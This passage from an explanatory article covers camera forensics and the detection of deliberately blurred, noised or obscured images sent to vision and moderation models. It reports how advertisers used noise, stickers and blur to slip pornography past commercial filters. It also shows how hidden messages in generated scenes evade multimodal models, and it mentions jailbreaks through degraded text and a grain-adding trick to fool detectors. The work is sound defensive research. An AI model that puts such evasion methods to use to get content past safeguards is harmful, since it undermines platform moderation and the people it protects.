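# Detecting manipulated or deliberately blurred inputs to deployed vision models

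## How does an image become blurred, and what traces does a camera leave?

A vision model is a program that takes an image and outputs information about it, such as which objects are in view, whose face it shows, or whether a post breaks a platform's rules. Anyone with access to a deployed model can send it images, and some people have a reason to prevent it from recognising what those images show. They may blur a face or number plate, cover part of the scene, or add a faint pattern computed to make the model misread the image. Detecting manipulated inputs means distinguishing these images from ordinary ones, many of which are also blurred, noisy and heavily compressed.

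Deliberate blur is hard to detect because every camera produces some blur. A photo of a document that is accidentally out of focus can look much like one blurred on purpose. McCloskey, Chen and Yu, in *Focus Manipulation Detection via Photometric Histogram Analysis*, point out that artificial blur can hide important details while resembling natural blur. The differences are mostly too subtle to see, and lie in small regularities that the lens, sensor and camera software leave in the pixel values. Editing disturbs only some of these regularities, so it helps to know where each one comes from.

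### From light to file

A pinhole admits only a narrow beam of light from each point in a scene, so it forms a sharp but very dark picture. A lens gathers a much wider beam from each point and focuses it, as Chugunov (2025) describes in *Neural Field Representations of Mobile Computational Photography*. No lens does this perfectly. Straight lines curve, corners darken, and colours separate slightly because glass bends each wavelength by a different amount. Böhme and Kirchner (2016), in *Media Forensics*, consider colour separation perhaps the most useful of these flaws to an investigator. It makes the red or blue layer slightly larger or smaller than the green one, producing coloured fringes along edges. The direction of the fringes depends on where the edge lies in the frame, so if someone copies an object from one part of a picture to another, its fringes may point the wrong way.

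The sensor behind the lens is a grid of photodiodes that turn light into electric charge, which the camera amplifies and converts into numbers. Random fluctuations in these readings are called noise. Each photodiode also responds slightly more or less strongly than its neighbours, in a pattern that stays the same from one photograph to the next. Forensic analysts call this pattern photo-response non-uniformity and use it as a fingerprint of the individual camera.

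Photodiodes measure how much light arrives, but not its colour. Manufacturers therefore cover them with a mosaic of colour filters, usually the Bayer pattern, in which every square of four pixels has two green filters, one red and one blue. Software then estimates the two missing colours at each pixel from the surrounding pixels, which is called demosaicing. Two thirds of the colour values in a finished photograph are estimated this way (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021, *Mobile Computational Photography*). Because the mosaic repeats across the whole frame, the estimated values depend on their neighbours in a periodic pattern. Smoothing a region afterwards weakens the pattern there.

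A dedicated chip then balances the colours, reduces noise and applies a tone curve, which squeezes the sensor's 1,024 to 16,384 brightness levels into the 256 or 1,024 of the output file. Because these levels are whole numbers, adjusting the tones of the finished picture merges some pairs of levels and leaves other levels empty. Böhme and Kirchner showed this by changing the tones of only the lower half of a greyscale photograph. In that half, the count of pixels at each brightness level had gaps at the dark end and spikes at the bright end, while the counts for the untouched half stayed smooth.

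The last stage is compression, usually JPEG. It cuts the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of every pattern to a multiple of a fixed step. The rounding removes fine detail and leaves faint seams every eight pixels, along with pattern strengths that cluster on multiples of the step. Saving the image again with different settings rounds these strengths a second time.

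Phones depart from this textbook chain. They typically take a rapid burst of frames and merge them, and Chugunov thinks it very likely that most digital photographs are now made this way. Averaging frames of a still scene lowers noise by the square root of their number, so nine frames reduce it to a third. When something moves, the frames no longer match. Google's HDR+ method, which Delbracio and colleagues describe, merges the burst tile by tile and merges less where the frames disagree, so noise can vary across a photograph that nobody has edited. Industrial camera measurement faces the same difficulty. Jähne reports in *Performance Characterization of Modern Image Sensors and Cameras* that a simple linear model no longer suffices for a growing number of cameras. The measurement standard EMVA 1288 has therefore included, since June 2021, a second procedure that treats the camera as a black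 box. A detector that relies on the textbook chain may work well on images from an older camera and misjudge those from a current phone.

### The blur model and its kernels

Most work on blur starts from one equation:

g = h ∗ f + n

Here f is the image that a perfectly focused, motionless camera would form, g is the image the real camera records, and n is noise. The point spread function, or blur kernel, h is the pattern into which a single point of light spreads. The star means convolution, which replaces every point of f with a copy of h, scaled to that point's brightness, and adds up the overlapping copies. The weights in h add up to one, so blur spreads light without changing the total. Each pixel of h ∗ f is therefore a weighted average of nearby pixels in f, and fine black and white stripes average out to grey.

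A single h for the whole frame is a simplification. Objects at different distances blur by different amounts, so Galetto and Deng (2021), in *Single Image Deep Defocus Estimation and Its Applications*, let the width of the kernel change from pixel to pixel. They also give the standard formula for defocus. Light from an out-of-focus point meets the sensor as a small disc, the circle of confusion, whose diameter is

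c = A · F · |S₂ − S₁| / (S₂ · (S₁ − F))

where A is the width of the aperture, F the focal length, S₁ the distance at which the lens is focused and S₂ the distance of the object. Take a 50 mm lens with an aperture 28 mm wide, focused on a face 2 metres away. A point on a wall at 4 metres becomes a disc about 0.36 mm across, or some 90 pixels on a sensor with pixels of 4 thousandths of a millimetre. A phone with a 4 mm lens and a 2.2 mm aperture turns the same point into a disc of about one and a half of its smaller pixels. Phones cannot blur a background optically to any great extent, which is why their makers do it in software.

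Motion gives a different kernel: a path. While the shutter is open, the sensor adds up everything that falls on it, and the formula in *Rethinking Blur Synthesis for Deep Real-World Image Deblurring* (2022) is simply an average over the exposure time T:

g = (1/T) ∫ S(t) dt, with t running from 0 to T

If the hand holding the camera trembles, each point of light appears as the same small squiggle, brightest where the movement was slowest. If the camera is still and a car passes, only the car is blurred.

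In *Realistic Blur Synthesis for Learning Image Deblurring*, Rim, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how closely a computer can copy real camera blur. They mounted two sensors behind one lens, held the rig by hand, and exposed one sensor for 1/10 of a second while the other took nine sharp frames of 1/200 of a second each. Averaging the sharp frames should reproduce the blurred one, but the results differed from the real blur in four ways: the motion path broke up into steps, overexposed highlights looked wrong, the noise did not match, and the camera's own processing was missing.

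Software smoothing often uses a Gaussian kernel, a bell-shaped kernel whose weights are proportional to exp(−(x² + y²) / 2σ²), where σ sets the width. Researchers also use the Gaussian to approximate defocus, and this approximation has some basis in physics. *Point Spread Function Estimation of Defocus* (2022) explains that light waves interfere at the edge of the aperture, so the real defocus disc has a bright centre and soft edges.

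How well a Gaussian approximates defocus blur depends on the purpose. Saadat (2026), in *Defocus Aberration Theory Confirms Gaussian Model in Most Imaging Devices*, calculated the effect of defocus for 1,225 combinations of camera settings, with objects within 10 per cent of the focused distance and blur discs of at most seven pixels. Saadat kept the combinations where the Gaussian differed from the calculated curve by no more than 1 per cent on average. After further limits on focal length, pixel size and blur width, 157 remained. This supports the Gaussian for slight defocus, though less broadly than the title suggests. The calculation also assumes that defocus is the lens's only flaw.

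Lee, Kim and Cho (2026), in *Realistic Compound-Lens Defocus Blur Synthesis*, computed blur kernels for 700 photographic lens designs and found that the kernels often become lopsided and intricate towards the edge of the frame. They then trained a deblurring network twice, once on images blurred with these kernels and once on images blurred with Gaussians of matching size. On real out-of-focus photographs, the network trained with lens kernels scored 24.74 decibels and the one trained with Gaussians scored 22.34, which corresponds to roughly 1.7 times the squared error. A Gaussian is adequate for estimating how blurred a region is, but it is a poor approximation of the blur a particular lens would produce.

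A disc-shaped kernel does not prove that a lens produced the blur. Apple's portrait mode, which blurs the background of iPhone photographs in software, also appears to use circular blur, according to *Apple's Synthetic Defocus Noise Pattern* (Vázquez-Padín, Pérez-González and Pérez-Miguélez, 2025).

### Noise, and why the order of events matters

Noise has two main sources. Light arrives as separate photons at random moments, so a photodiode that receives 100 photons per exposure on average will typically count about 10 more or fewer in any one exposure. This variation, called shot noise, follows the Poisson distribution, in which the variance (the square of the typical deviation) equals the mean. At 10,000 photons the typical deviation rises to 100, but this is only 1 per cent of the signal, compared with 10 per cent at 100 photons. Read noise comes from the electronics, follows a bell curve,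 and is the same size in dark and bright areas. In raw sensor data, the variance of the combined noise therefore rises in a straight line with brightness, from a constant floor set by the read noise.

The rest of the camera bends that line. McCloskey and colleagues write the variance in the finished image as

σ² = r′² A² (K·E + D + R²) + q²/12

E is the number of electrons that the light releases, K is the pixel's sensitivity, D is the average stray charge from heat, R² is the variance of the read noise, and A is now the gain of the amplifier. r′ is the slope of the tone curve at that brightness, and q is the step between neighbouring digital values. By this formula, two regions of different brightness should differ in noise, so some earlier forensic methods were mistaken to treat any such difference as a sign of editing. It is more informative to compare the noise in regions of the same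 brightness.

At the sensor, the error in one pixel has little to do with the error in the next, according to *Generating Training Data for Denoising Real RGB Images via Camera Pipeline Simulation* (2019). This is what makes the order of events matter. Optical blur happens before the sensor records anything, so the noise arrives on top of an already blurred picture:

h ∗ f + n

Software blur works on a picture that already contains noise, and smooths both. With s for the software's kernel,

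s ∗ (f + n) = s ∗ f + s ∗ n

Averaging independent errors makes them partly cancel. The variance is multiplied by the sum of the squared weights in s, so a plain average over 5 by 5 pixels leaves one twenty-fifth of the variance and a fifth of the visible grain. The remaining grain is also smoother, because neighbouring pixels are now averages of mostly the same original pixels. Blurring a photo of a wall in software therefore removes most of its grain, whereas an out-of-focus lens leaves the grain in place. McCloskey and colleagues built a forensic test on that difference.

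Bright lights also look different when blurred by a lens than when blurred by software. Suppose a street lamp sends the sensor a hundred times more light than it needs to register white. If the lens spreads that light evenly over 25 pixels, each still receives four times the amount needed, and the lamp appears as a solid white disc. If the lamp is in focus, the sensor records it only as white, and software that spreads this value over 25 pixels gives each 4 per cent of white, which leaves a dim smudge. The tone curve creates another difference, because a lens mixes light before the curve is applied, whereas an editing program usually averages the values afterwards.

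Few files show these contrasts clearly, because the camera's own noise reduction and JPEG compression also smooth unmanipulated pictures. Conversely, Apple's Portrait mode adds noise to areas it has blurred. It estimates the distance of each part of the scene, blurs the background accordingly, and then adds artificial noise scaled to the brightness of the blurred areas and the camera's sensitivity setting. Without this noise, the background would look unnaturally clean beside the sharp subject.

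### Three origins of blur

Accidental optical blur comes from missed focus, a trembling hand, a moving subject or a dirty lens. Software blur is added after the sensor records the image. Induced blur is optical blur that someone causes on purpose, for example by smearing the lens, forcing the wrong focus, knocking the camera or aiming sound at the parts that stabilize the image.

Many systems treat all blur as accidental. Galetto and Deng's method does so, which is reasonable for its purpose of improving photographs. It uses the amount of blur in each patch to estimate how far the object lies from the plane of focus. To train the network, they blurred sharp patches in software with Gaussians of 19 widths, and the network then sorted test patches into the resulting 20 levels with 97 per cent accuracy. This training doesn't teach the network to distinguish blur caused by a lens from blur added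 in an editing program. If someone blurred a number plate in a photograph, the network would probably place the plate well outside the plane of focus, even if the bumper of the same car was sharp.

Blur does not always come from optics, and checking the noise can help identify cases where it doesn't. But this check can't show whether optical blur was deliberate. When someone smears grease on a security camera, the light is blurred before it reaches the sensor, and noise, demosaicing and compression follow as usual, so the image has all the normal traces of a camera. Evidence that the blur was induced has to come from elsewhere, such as earlier frames from the same camera or its motion sensors.

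Origin and intent are separate matters in any case. Portrait mode is software blur, and millions of people use it to flatter their friends.

### How often a detector is wrong

Böhme and Kirchner describe image forensics as a statistical test of whether an image fits the range of authentic ones. They consider that range arguably unknowable, and nobody knows it exactly, so every practical detector computes a score and flags images that pass a threshold. A detector's true-positive rate is the share of manipulated images it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of authentic images it flags. A stricter threshold lowers both rates.

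A detector needs a low false-positive rate because innocent images usually far outnumber manipulated ones. If a million uploads include 100 manipulated images, a detector with a true-positive rate of 98 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent will catch 98 of them and also flag 9,999 innocent images. Camera fingerprinting can achieve a much lower false-positive rate. In a test on more than a million images from 6,896 cameras, cited by Vázquez-Padín and colleagues, it matched 97.62 per cent of images to the right camera with one false alarm in 100,000. These figures hold for images like those in the test, but portrait-mode photographs from different iPhones can carry the same artificial noise pattern, and the method then wrongly matches one person's pictures to another person's phone. Vázquez-Padín and colleagues found that changing the threshold does not fix this.

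Both rates can also change once people learn how a detector works. An adaptive attacker knows the detector and designs the input to pass it. If the detector looks for missing grain, an obvious way to pass is to blur the image and then add grain, as portrait mode already does for appearance.

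## Who obscures images on purpose, and can a model be trained to see through it?

Many people obscure part of an image to protect privacy rather than to deceive, as when they blur a stranger's face before posting a holiday photo or cover the address on a letter. *Towards Targeted Obfuscation of Adversarial Unsafe Images* (Bethany, Seong and colleagues, 2023) presents uGuard, a system that finds and masks the harmful part of an image so that moderators and police investigators can study the rest without having to see the harmful content. A detector that reacts to every visible blur or black rectangle would flag all of these pictures.

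Someone who wants to get a forbidden image past a filter must stop the filter from recognising the content while keeping it recognisable to the intended audience, which limits how much of the image they can destroy. Obfuscation is a visible change that meets both conditions. Much of what researchers know about its use in practice comes from pornographic advertising.

### Pornographic advertisements on two Chinese platforms

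In *Stealthy Porn* (2019), Yuan, Tang and colleagues searched 4.04 million images they had collected in 2018 from Baidu Tieba, a large Chinese discussion forum, and Sina Weibo, a microblogging service. Both platforms ban pornography, but advertisers used it to promote pornographic apps and videos, and occasionally gambling sites or drugs, altering the pictures to keep them online. The researchers found 4,353 of these images. They counted an image only if it contained text or a QR code, showed explicit content, and passed at least one of four automatic filters: commercial ones from Google, Baidu and Clarifai, and an open-source one from Yahoo.

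The advertisers mostly used edits that any image program offers. They added noise to 48.9 per cent of the images, covered parts of 34.8 per cent, for example with stickers, rotated 24.9 per cent and blurred 19.0 per cent. These shares add up to more than 100 per cent because the advertisers often combined techniques, and 816 images had at least three. Noise and blur both make the edges of objects harder to detect, noise by hiding them under fine detail that doesn't belong to the scene and blur by making them fainter. Yuan and colleagues examined the first layer of Yahoo's neural network, which extracts edges, and found that the obfuscations badly degraded its output.

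Clarifai's filter caught 28.5 per cent of the 4,353 images and Yahoo's, the best of the four, caught 39.7 per cent. More than a third of the images (35.6 per cent) passed all four. Nearly two thirds passed at least one filter but were caught by another, so a platform that ran several would have caught many more than any single filter did. The filters would catch a higher share of pornographic advertising in general, because the researchers left out any image that all four had caught.

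The researchers also looked for adversarial perturbations, which are changes computed to make a model err and usually too faint to notice. They found no image that looked almost untouched and still passed every filter. To test whether their own detector could catch such images, they made 200 designed to fool Yahoo's filter. The filter passed all 200, and the detector caught 196. This makes it likely that the advertisers relied on a fixed set of ordinary edits. It is weaker evidence of what they would do today, because they don't need to compute perturbations as long as simple edits such as stickers get past the filters.

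The two platforms may also be unusual. Chinese censorship is strict and the platforms regularly remove explicit content, which gives advertisers a strong reason to disguise it. About one image in 930 in the main collection was an evasive advertisement. Yuan and colleagues found six among 80,000 images from popular Twitter posts, or about one in 13,000.

### Searching the clearest part of the image

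Malèna, the detector behind these findings, relies on advertisers usually leaving some explicit part of the picture fairly clear, because obscuring all of it would lose viewers' interest. Malèna first discards images without text or a QR code, because an advertisement needs contact details. A network called Mask R-CNN then finds each person and traces their outline. Malèna cuts out these regions and passes each one to a second network, which classifies it as explicit or not. The second network also receives the outline as a fourth channel alongside red, green and blue, so noise and patterns outside the body have less influence. Malèna flags the image if any region is classified as explicit.

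On 500 hand-labelled images, half of them evasive advertisements, Malèna flagged 233, 212 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of flagged images that were evasive, was 91 per cent. Its recall, the share of evasive images that it flagged, was 85 per cent. It missed 38 evasive images, 26 of them because the software failed to find the text at the first step. The false alarms included athletes, comic books, and close-ups of hands and feet. Evasive images were far rarer on the platforms than in this test, so the same error rates would give a much lower precision there.

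The second network's performance depended heavily on its innocent training images. When few of them showed bare skin, it could not distinguish sport from pornography. With only photographs of celebrities as innocent examples, it had a 64 per cent chance of scoring a random evasive image above a random innocent one, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The chance rose to 72 per cent when the researchers added images of women in everyday clothes, and to 94 per cent when they added athletes and pictures of single body parts or garments.

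Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew Malèna's design could defeat it by obscuring the contact details more thoroughly, or by altering the image so that Mask R-CNN no longer detects a person in it.

The advertisers also reuse pictures, which offers another way to catch them. Of the 4,353 images, 3,981 shared explicit content with at least one other. The largest campaign posted 1,325 images from 1,314 accounts, and 1,238 of them were variants of a single picture with different combinations of noise, blur, stickers and colour changes. Once a moderator has identified one variant, software that matches distinctive points between images can find others, even when a classifier fails to recognise what they show.

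### Commercial filters since 2019

At about the same time, Goodman and Wei (2019) tested general image classifiers in *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations*. They altered 100 photographs of cats and sent them to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai. With enough noise, three of the services mislabelled almost every cat, and Amazon's mislabelled about half. Microsoft's result overstates the effect of the noise, because its service recognised only 58 of the cats in the unaltered photographs.

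Goodman and Wei used blur as a defence against random noise and did not test it as an attack. They used a median filter against scattered black and white pixels. It replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, which removes isolated extremes. They also trained a classifier on rotated and greyscale pictures, which lowered its accuracy on ordinary images only from 99.5 to 98.5 per cent. They report that these measures worked well, but they tested them on their own small classifier, which had to distinguish only four kinds of animal, and against edits they had prepared for.

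Replacing the older classifiers with more capable models has not solved the problem. OpenAI says its moderation service is built on GPT-4o, a multimodal model that takes images as well as text and answers in words. In *Old Tricks, New Models*, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) sent about 600,000 queries to the moderation services of OpenAI, Amazon and Google, using seven simple edits that included two kinds of blur. They counted only images that a service had flagged in their original form. All three services stopped flagging some of these images after the edits, although people could still recognise the content, and the rate varied widely with the service and the type of image. Alecci and colleagues conclude that a platform should treat any such service as one layer of a larger system.

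### Training on obscured images

An obvious remedy is to train a model on obscured images. Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2023), from Google and Google DeepMind, tested how much this helps in *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations*. They applied 22 obfuscations to ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. These included overlaid patterns, changed colours, distorted shapes and blends with other pictures, and resembled edits that people had used against Google's own filters. For each obfuscation, the team searched for settings that confused a strong classifier, then checked 50 sample images by eye and accepted the settings only if at most two had become unrecognisable. The models had to sort each picture into one of 16 broad categories, such as dog or bird.

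Models could train on 19 of the obfuscations. The researchers held back the other three for the final test: a coloured pattern laid over the image, a layer of low-contrast triangles, and a perspective distortion combined with another photograph. A model received credit for an image only if it recognised the image under all three. This worst-case scoring reflects the position of an attacker, who can try several edits and keep whichever works. It is also severe, because a model that recognised 80 per cent of images under each edit, with independent errors, would score only 51 per cent.

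Even small networks achieved high accuracy on the 19 obfuscations they had trained on, and they also became slightly better at recognising unaltered pictures. They improved much less on the three obfuscations they had never seen. ResNet-200, a large network of an older design, trained on all 19 and still did clearly worse than several bigger, mostly newer networks that had trained on none. Adding an obfuscation to the training raised accuracy sharply when it happened to resemble a held-out one, and otherwise made little difference. Four training methods that other researchers had designed for data that differ from the training set brought no significant gain.

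Within each family of networks, larger versions were more robust. MixUp, which blends pairs of images, was the most effective of seven general ways to vary the training images. Training a vision transformer, a newer type of network, on the 19 obfuscations significantly raised its accuracy on two of the three held-out ones. Training on known obfuscations therefore gives some protection against new ones, but a platform can't rely on it.

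In adversarial training, developers train a model on images with small perturbations computed to cause errors, so that it learns to resist them. Stimberg and colleagues found that this lowered accuracy on the held-out obfuscations, which they consider understandable because obfuscations often change an image drastically. Adversarial training is therefore an awkward choice for a moderation system, since Yuan and colleagues found visible edits in use but no computed perturbations.

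The benchmark uses the same obfuscations for every model and every type of picture, whereas a real attacker can adjust an edit after each failed attempt. A model could therefore perform worse against a persistent attacker than it does on the benchmark.

Detectors can still be useful given these results because their task is easier. A classifier must identify what is under a pattern, while a detector only has to flag that someone has added one, so that a person or a second model can examine the image. However, detectors trained on known edits may also perform poorly on new ones. Measurements of blur, noise and compression are attractive because they compare an image with what cameras normally produce, so they don't require a complete list of obfuscations.

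### Messages hidden in generated scenes

People can now use image generators to disguise a message without covering or damaging anything in the picture. In an ordinary-looking scene, such as a crowd on a city street, the light and dark areas can form a word that viewers see from a distance but not up close. *Hate in Plain Sight* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites a report that people have already spread antisemitic and neo-Nazi symbols this way.

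Qu and colleagues generated 1,860 such images from 62 slurs and hate symbols. Three annotators judged that 1,571 of them contained the message, though in 540 of these they could see it only with help such as blurring or shrinking the picture. The best of six moderation classifiers flagged 20.9 per cent of the hidden slurs and 24.5 per cent of the hidden symbols. None of nine multimodal models exceeded 10.2 per cent, even with prompts that mentioned optical illusions. GPT-4o had recognised all 62 messages when they were not hidden, so its failure was not due to a lack of knowledge.

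The likely cause is the image encoder, the part of a model that converts a picture into numbers. Qu and colleagues examined CLIP, an encoder many open models use, and found that images of the same scene had similar encodings whatever message they contained. This means the encoder captured the street or the forest but mostly missed the larger shape.

In these images, fine detail makes up the scene and broad shapes make up the message, so smoothing removes the scene and leaves the message visible. Qu and colleagues blurred the images and then applied histogram equalisation, which spreads the brightness levels to increase contrast. GPT-4o's detection rate rose from 3 to 70 per cent, and Q16's, an open moderation classifier, rose from 21 to 82 per cent.

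Shrinking an image has a similar effect. *SemVink* (Li, Cai and Wang, 2025) tested 11 multimodal models on 112 pictures with hidden words or objects. No model found more than 5.4 per cent of either kind when asked directly. Naming the hidden word or object in the question barely helped. After the researchers shrank the pictures to between 32 and 128 pixels, the models identified 91 to 100 per cent. Adjusting only brightness and contrast mostly failed.

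A high detection rate is easy to achieve if false alarms don't count. Qu and colleagues tested smoothing only on hateful images, so a model that answered "yes" to every smoothed image would have scored 100 per cent. Chen and Soydaner (2026), in *Now You See the Hate*, also included harmless illusions that concealed digits. They reported balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hateful images caught and the share of harmless ones accepted. Guessing would score 50 per cent. With fixed filters such as smoothing, and no further training, balanced accuracy was at most about 60 per cent.

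Their own method reached 93.2 per cent. It produces seven versions of each image, including a smoothed one, one that emphasises edges, and three that separate foreground from background. It then compares each version with the same version of known slurs and symbols, and a trained component sets the weight of each comparison. For hidden words, the smoothed version received most of the weight, and for both words and symbols its weight increased as the message became fainter. A similar network given only the original image scored 79.5 per cent. Smoothing does help to reveal hidden messages, provided that a model is also trained to recognise which of the revealed shapes are hateful.

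The method still rejected about one in eleven of the harmless digit illusions. The test contained no ordinary photographs, which would make up nearly all of a platform's uploads, so it doesn't measure the false-positive rate in normal use. The failures of GPT-4o and the other 2025 models also don't show how well their successors handle these images.

### Blur and multimodal models

Blurring an image enough to reveal a large hidden word will also erase small print. Xing, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested three small open models on images with added noise, blur, snow and fog. Blur did the most damage when the task was to recognise objects or read text. On TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in photographs, defocus blur reduced the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-VL-3B from 77.9 to 54.2 per cent.

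Some other scores stayed level or rose. LLaVA-1.5, for example, went from 23.3 to 24.4 per cent on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with pictures. Xing and colleagues, who call this a paradox, found that LLaVA's attention became more concentrated as image quality fell, and suggest that degradation may help a model focus on the relevant parts of an image. A simpler possibility is that some tests hardly depend on the image. LLaVA did poorly on MathVista even with clear pictures. Qwen, which answered 61.6 per cent of the questions correctly with clear pictures, lost five points under either kind of blur.

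*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) measured how much benchmark scores depend on images by removing the images. Nine open models lost an average of 46.7 percentage points on MMBench, a general test of visual understanding, but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions. Blur can lower the score only slightly when the image contributes so little, so an unchanged score on a benchmark like MMMU-Pro is poor evidence that a model can cope with blurred input.

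The same researchers applied 49 kinds of distortion and found that how severe a distortion looked was a weak guide to how much it hurt performance. Mild glass blur, which imitates the view through frosted glass, lowered the models' MMBench scores by 8.1 points, whereas severe darkening lowered them by 1.6. Mild glass blur was even more harmful than severe glass blur. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from resampling and from elastic distortion, which bends the image locally. Saxena and colleagues suspect the encoder design is responsible. Most of these models cut an image into small square patches, and shifting pixels changes the contents of a patch more than darkening does.

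Encoders also differ in how well they withstand blur. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Tu and colleagues compared 84 versions of CLIP and found that the encoder's architecture strongly affected its sensitivity. A quality gate, which rejects images too poor to analyse, therefore has to suit the model it filters for. If its designers choose the threshold by eye, the gate may accept images the model misreads and reject others the model could handle.

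Xing et al. and Saxena et al. both added the blur in software, which only approximates camera blur. A lens that blurs a picture equally may therefore cause a somewhat larger or smaller loss.

Poor image quality can make a model less safe as well as less accurate. In *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak*, Song, Han and colleagues (2026) found that multimodal models behave less safely when the text in an image is degraded but still legible. They propose that a system transcribe the text first and judge it in a separate step.

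### Restoring an image before classifying it

A system could try to remove the blur from an image before passing it to the model. Xing and colleagues did this with NAFNet, a network for restoring images, and then repeated the TextVQA questions.

| Accuracy on TextVQA (per cent) | Clear image | Motion blur | Motion blur, restored | Defocus blur | Defocus blur, restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 58.2 | 54.3 | 56.8 | 54.1 | 53.8 |
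| LLaVA-1.6 (7B) | 63.8 | 55.1 | 59.4 | 51.5 | 51.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL (3B) | 77.9 | 61.4 | 70.3 | 54.2 | 53.9 |

Restoration recovered roughly half of the performance lost to motion blur, but almost none of that lost to defocus blur. This may be because NAFNet's developers trained the restoration network's public deblurring versions on motion blur. A system that can't identify the type of blur may therefore apply a restoration model that barely helps.

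Restoration can also do harm. Motion blur reduced Qwen's accuracy on MathVista from 61.6 to 56.6 per cent, and restoration reduced it further, to 48.6. Restoration poses a more basic problem when the content matters as evidence, because strong blur removes fine detail and a restoration network fills the gap with detail typical of its training pictures. A restored licence plate can therefore show a sharp but incorrect number.

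Rebuilding an image is more promising when its fine detail has been altered rather than removed. Small computed perturbations reduced the share of unsafe images that Clarifai's detector caught from 80 to as little as 22 per cent, and Google's from 90 to 76. To counter such perturbations, Bethany and colleagues designed uGuard to replace an image's fine detail with detail typical of unaltered pictures before analysing it. This successfully reconstructed 90.9 per cent of the unsafe images in their tests. The design assumes that defenders already know which types of attack to expect, so it shares the main weakness of training on known obfuscations.

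### Identity checks and insurance claims

None of these studies measured how often people deliberately blur pictures in identity checks or insurance claims. The figures from Tieba and Weibo can't fill that gap, because the senders have different aims. An advertiser needs the audience to recognise the content, but someone who photographs a passport with an altered date, or claims for a dent that was there before the accident, gains most if neither a person nor a machine can make out the detail.

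Malèna's method of searching for the clearest region is of little use here, because the sender has no reason to leave the important part clear. An insurer would have to look at where the blur falls, for instance whether the date is blurred while the print around it is sharp. To decide how suspicious to be of a blurred photo, the insurer would also need to know from its own records how often fraudulent claims include one and how often honest customers send one just as blurred.

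## How is blur measured, and what does a low sharpness score show?

An insurer has to express blur as a number to judge whether the date on a document is blurrier than the print around it. There is usually no sharp original for comparison, so the insurer needs a no-reference measure, which is computed from the image alone. The simplest no-reference measures are sharpness scores, which fall as fine detail disappears. *State of the Art of Quality Assessment of Facial Images* (Merkle, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2022), a survey for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), describes more than a dozen. Most respond to the way blur makes abrupt changes in brightness gradual.

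### One row of pixels

Suppose a row of 100 pixels has a brightness of 0 on the left and 100 on the right, with a single jump in between. The Laplacian measures how much the slope of the brightness changes at each pixel. In a row it is the second difference,

L(i) = I(i − 1) − 2·I(i) + I(i + 1)

where I(i) is the brightness of pixel i. L is zero wherever brightness stays constant or rises steadily. At the jump it is 100 on one side and −100 on the other, and the squares of these values add up to 20,000. If blur spreads the same rise over four equal steps of 25, L differs from zero only where the slope begins and ends. Its values there are 25 and −25, whose squares add up to 1,250, a sixteenth of the earlier total.

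A common sharpness score, the variance of the Laplacian, is the average of L² minus the square of the average L. In both rows, the positive and negative values of L cancel, so the score is the sum of L² divided by 100 pixels, which is 200 for the sharp row and 12.5 for the blurred one. In a full image, L is usually the sum of the four neighbouring pixels minus four times the pixel itself.

Gradient energy is the sum of the squared first differences, G(i) = I(i + 1) − I(i). In the same example, it falls from 10,000 for the sharp row to 2,500 for the blurred row. The squaring is essential because the sharp row has one difference of 100 and the blurred row has four of 25, so without it both would add up to 100. The image version, known as Tenengrad, estimates the horizontal and vertical slopes with a pair of small filters called Sobel filters.

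This may help explain a result that *Face Image Quality Assessment* (2020) attributes to Hua and colleagues. They photographed an optical chart to measure how much contrast survived in fine detail, then compared the result with several blur measures computed on face images. Edge density, which is often computed as the average Sobel strength without squaring, had the lowest average correlation with the chart measurements.

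Noise causes more trouble because it varies from pixel to pixel and so produces large second differences. If the noise is independent across pixels with a standard deviation of 5, it adds an expected (1² + 2² + 1²) · 5² = 150 per pixel to L², or 15,000 over the row.

| Row of 100 pixels | Gradient energy | Sum of L² | Expected sum of L² with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp step from 0 to 100 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 35,000 |
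| Same rise over four steps | 2,500 | 1,250 | 16,250 |
| Sharp step from 0 to 25 | 625 | 1,250 | 16,250 |
| No edge | 0 | 0 | 15,000 |

A noisy blurred row therefore scores almost as high as a clean sharp one. Noise raises the score even more in a full image, where the squared weights of the usual Laplacian add up to 20 instead of 6, so the same noise adds 500 per pixel. First differences are less sensitive to noise, which adds only 50 per pixel to the gradient energy of a row.

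These figures are for optical blur. Software blur also smooths the noise. Averaging every four neighbouring pixels of the noisy sharp row produces the same four-step rise, but the expected total is only about 1,875. Two equally blurred edges can therefore differ almost ninefold in score, depending on whether the lens or software caused the blur.

### Frequencies, edge widths and re-blurring

Another approach measures how much of an image consists of fine detail. It uses the same kind of wave patterns as JPEG, which come from the discrete cosine transform (DCT), on a patch of M by M pixels. Call the strength of each pattern P(u, v), where u and v run from 0 to M − 1 and larger values mean finer waves. The share of high-frequency energy is

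H = Σ P(u, v)² over u + v ≥ M − 1, divided by Σ P(u, v)² over all patterns except u = v = 0

The excluded pattern is the patch's average brightness. The boundary at M − 1 comes from Golestaneh and Karam's *Spatially-Varying Blur Detection Based on Multiscale Fused and Sorted Transform Coefficients* (2017). Measures based on the Fourier transform work in much the same way.

Halving the contrast of a patch doesn't change H, because H is a ratio. Noise remains a problem, because independent noise has the same expected energy in every pattern. In a patch of 7 by 7 pixels, 28 of the 48 patterns count as high-frequency, so a photograph of a blank wall in which the only variation is noise has an H of about 58 per cent, far more than a clean, sharp vertical edge would give.

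Edge width is easier to interpret. The software follows the brightness across an edge and counts the pixels between the start and the end of the rise, which gives 1 for the sharp row and 4 for the blurred row at any contrast. Ferzli and Karam, whose method Merkle and colleagues describe, related this width to what people notice. Their just-noticeable blur model gives the probability that a viewer sees blur at an edge of width w as

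p = 1 − exp(−(w / w₀)^β)

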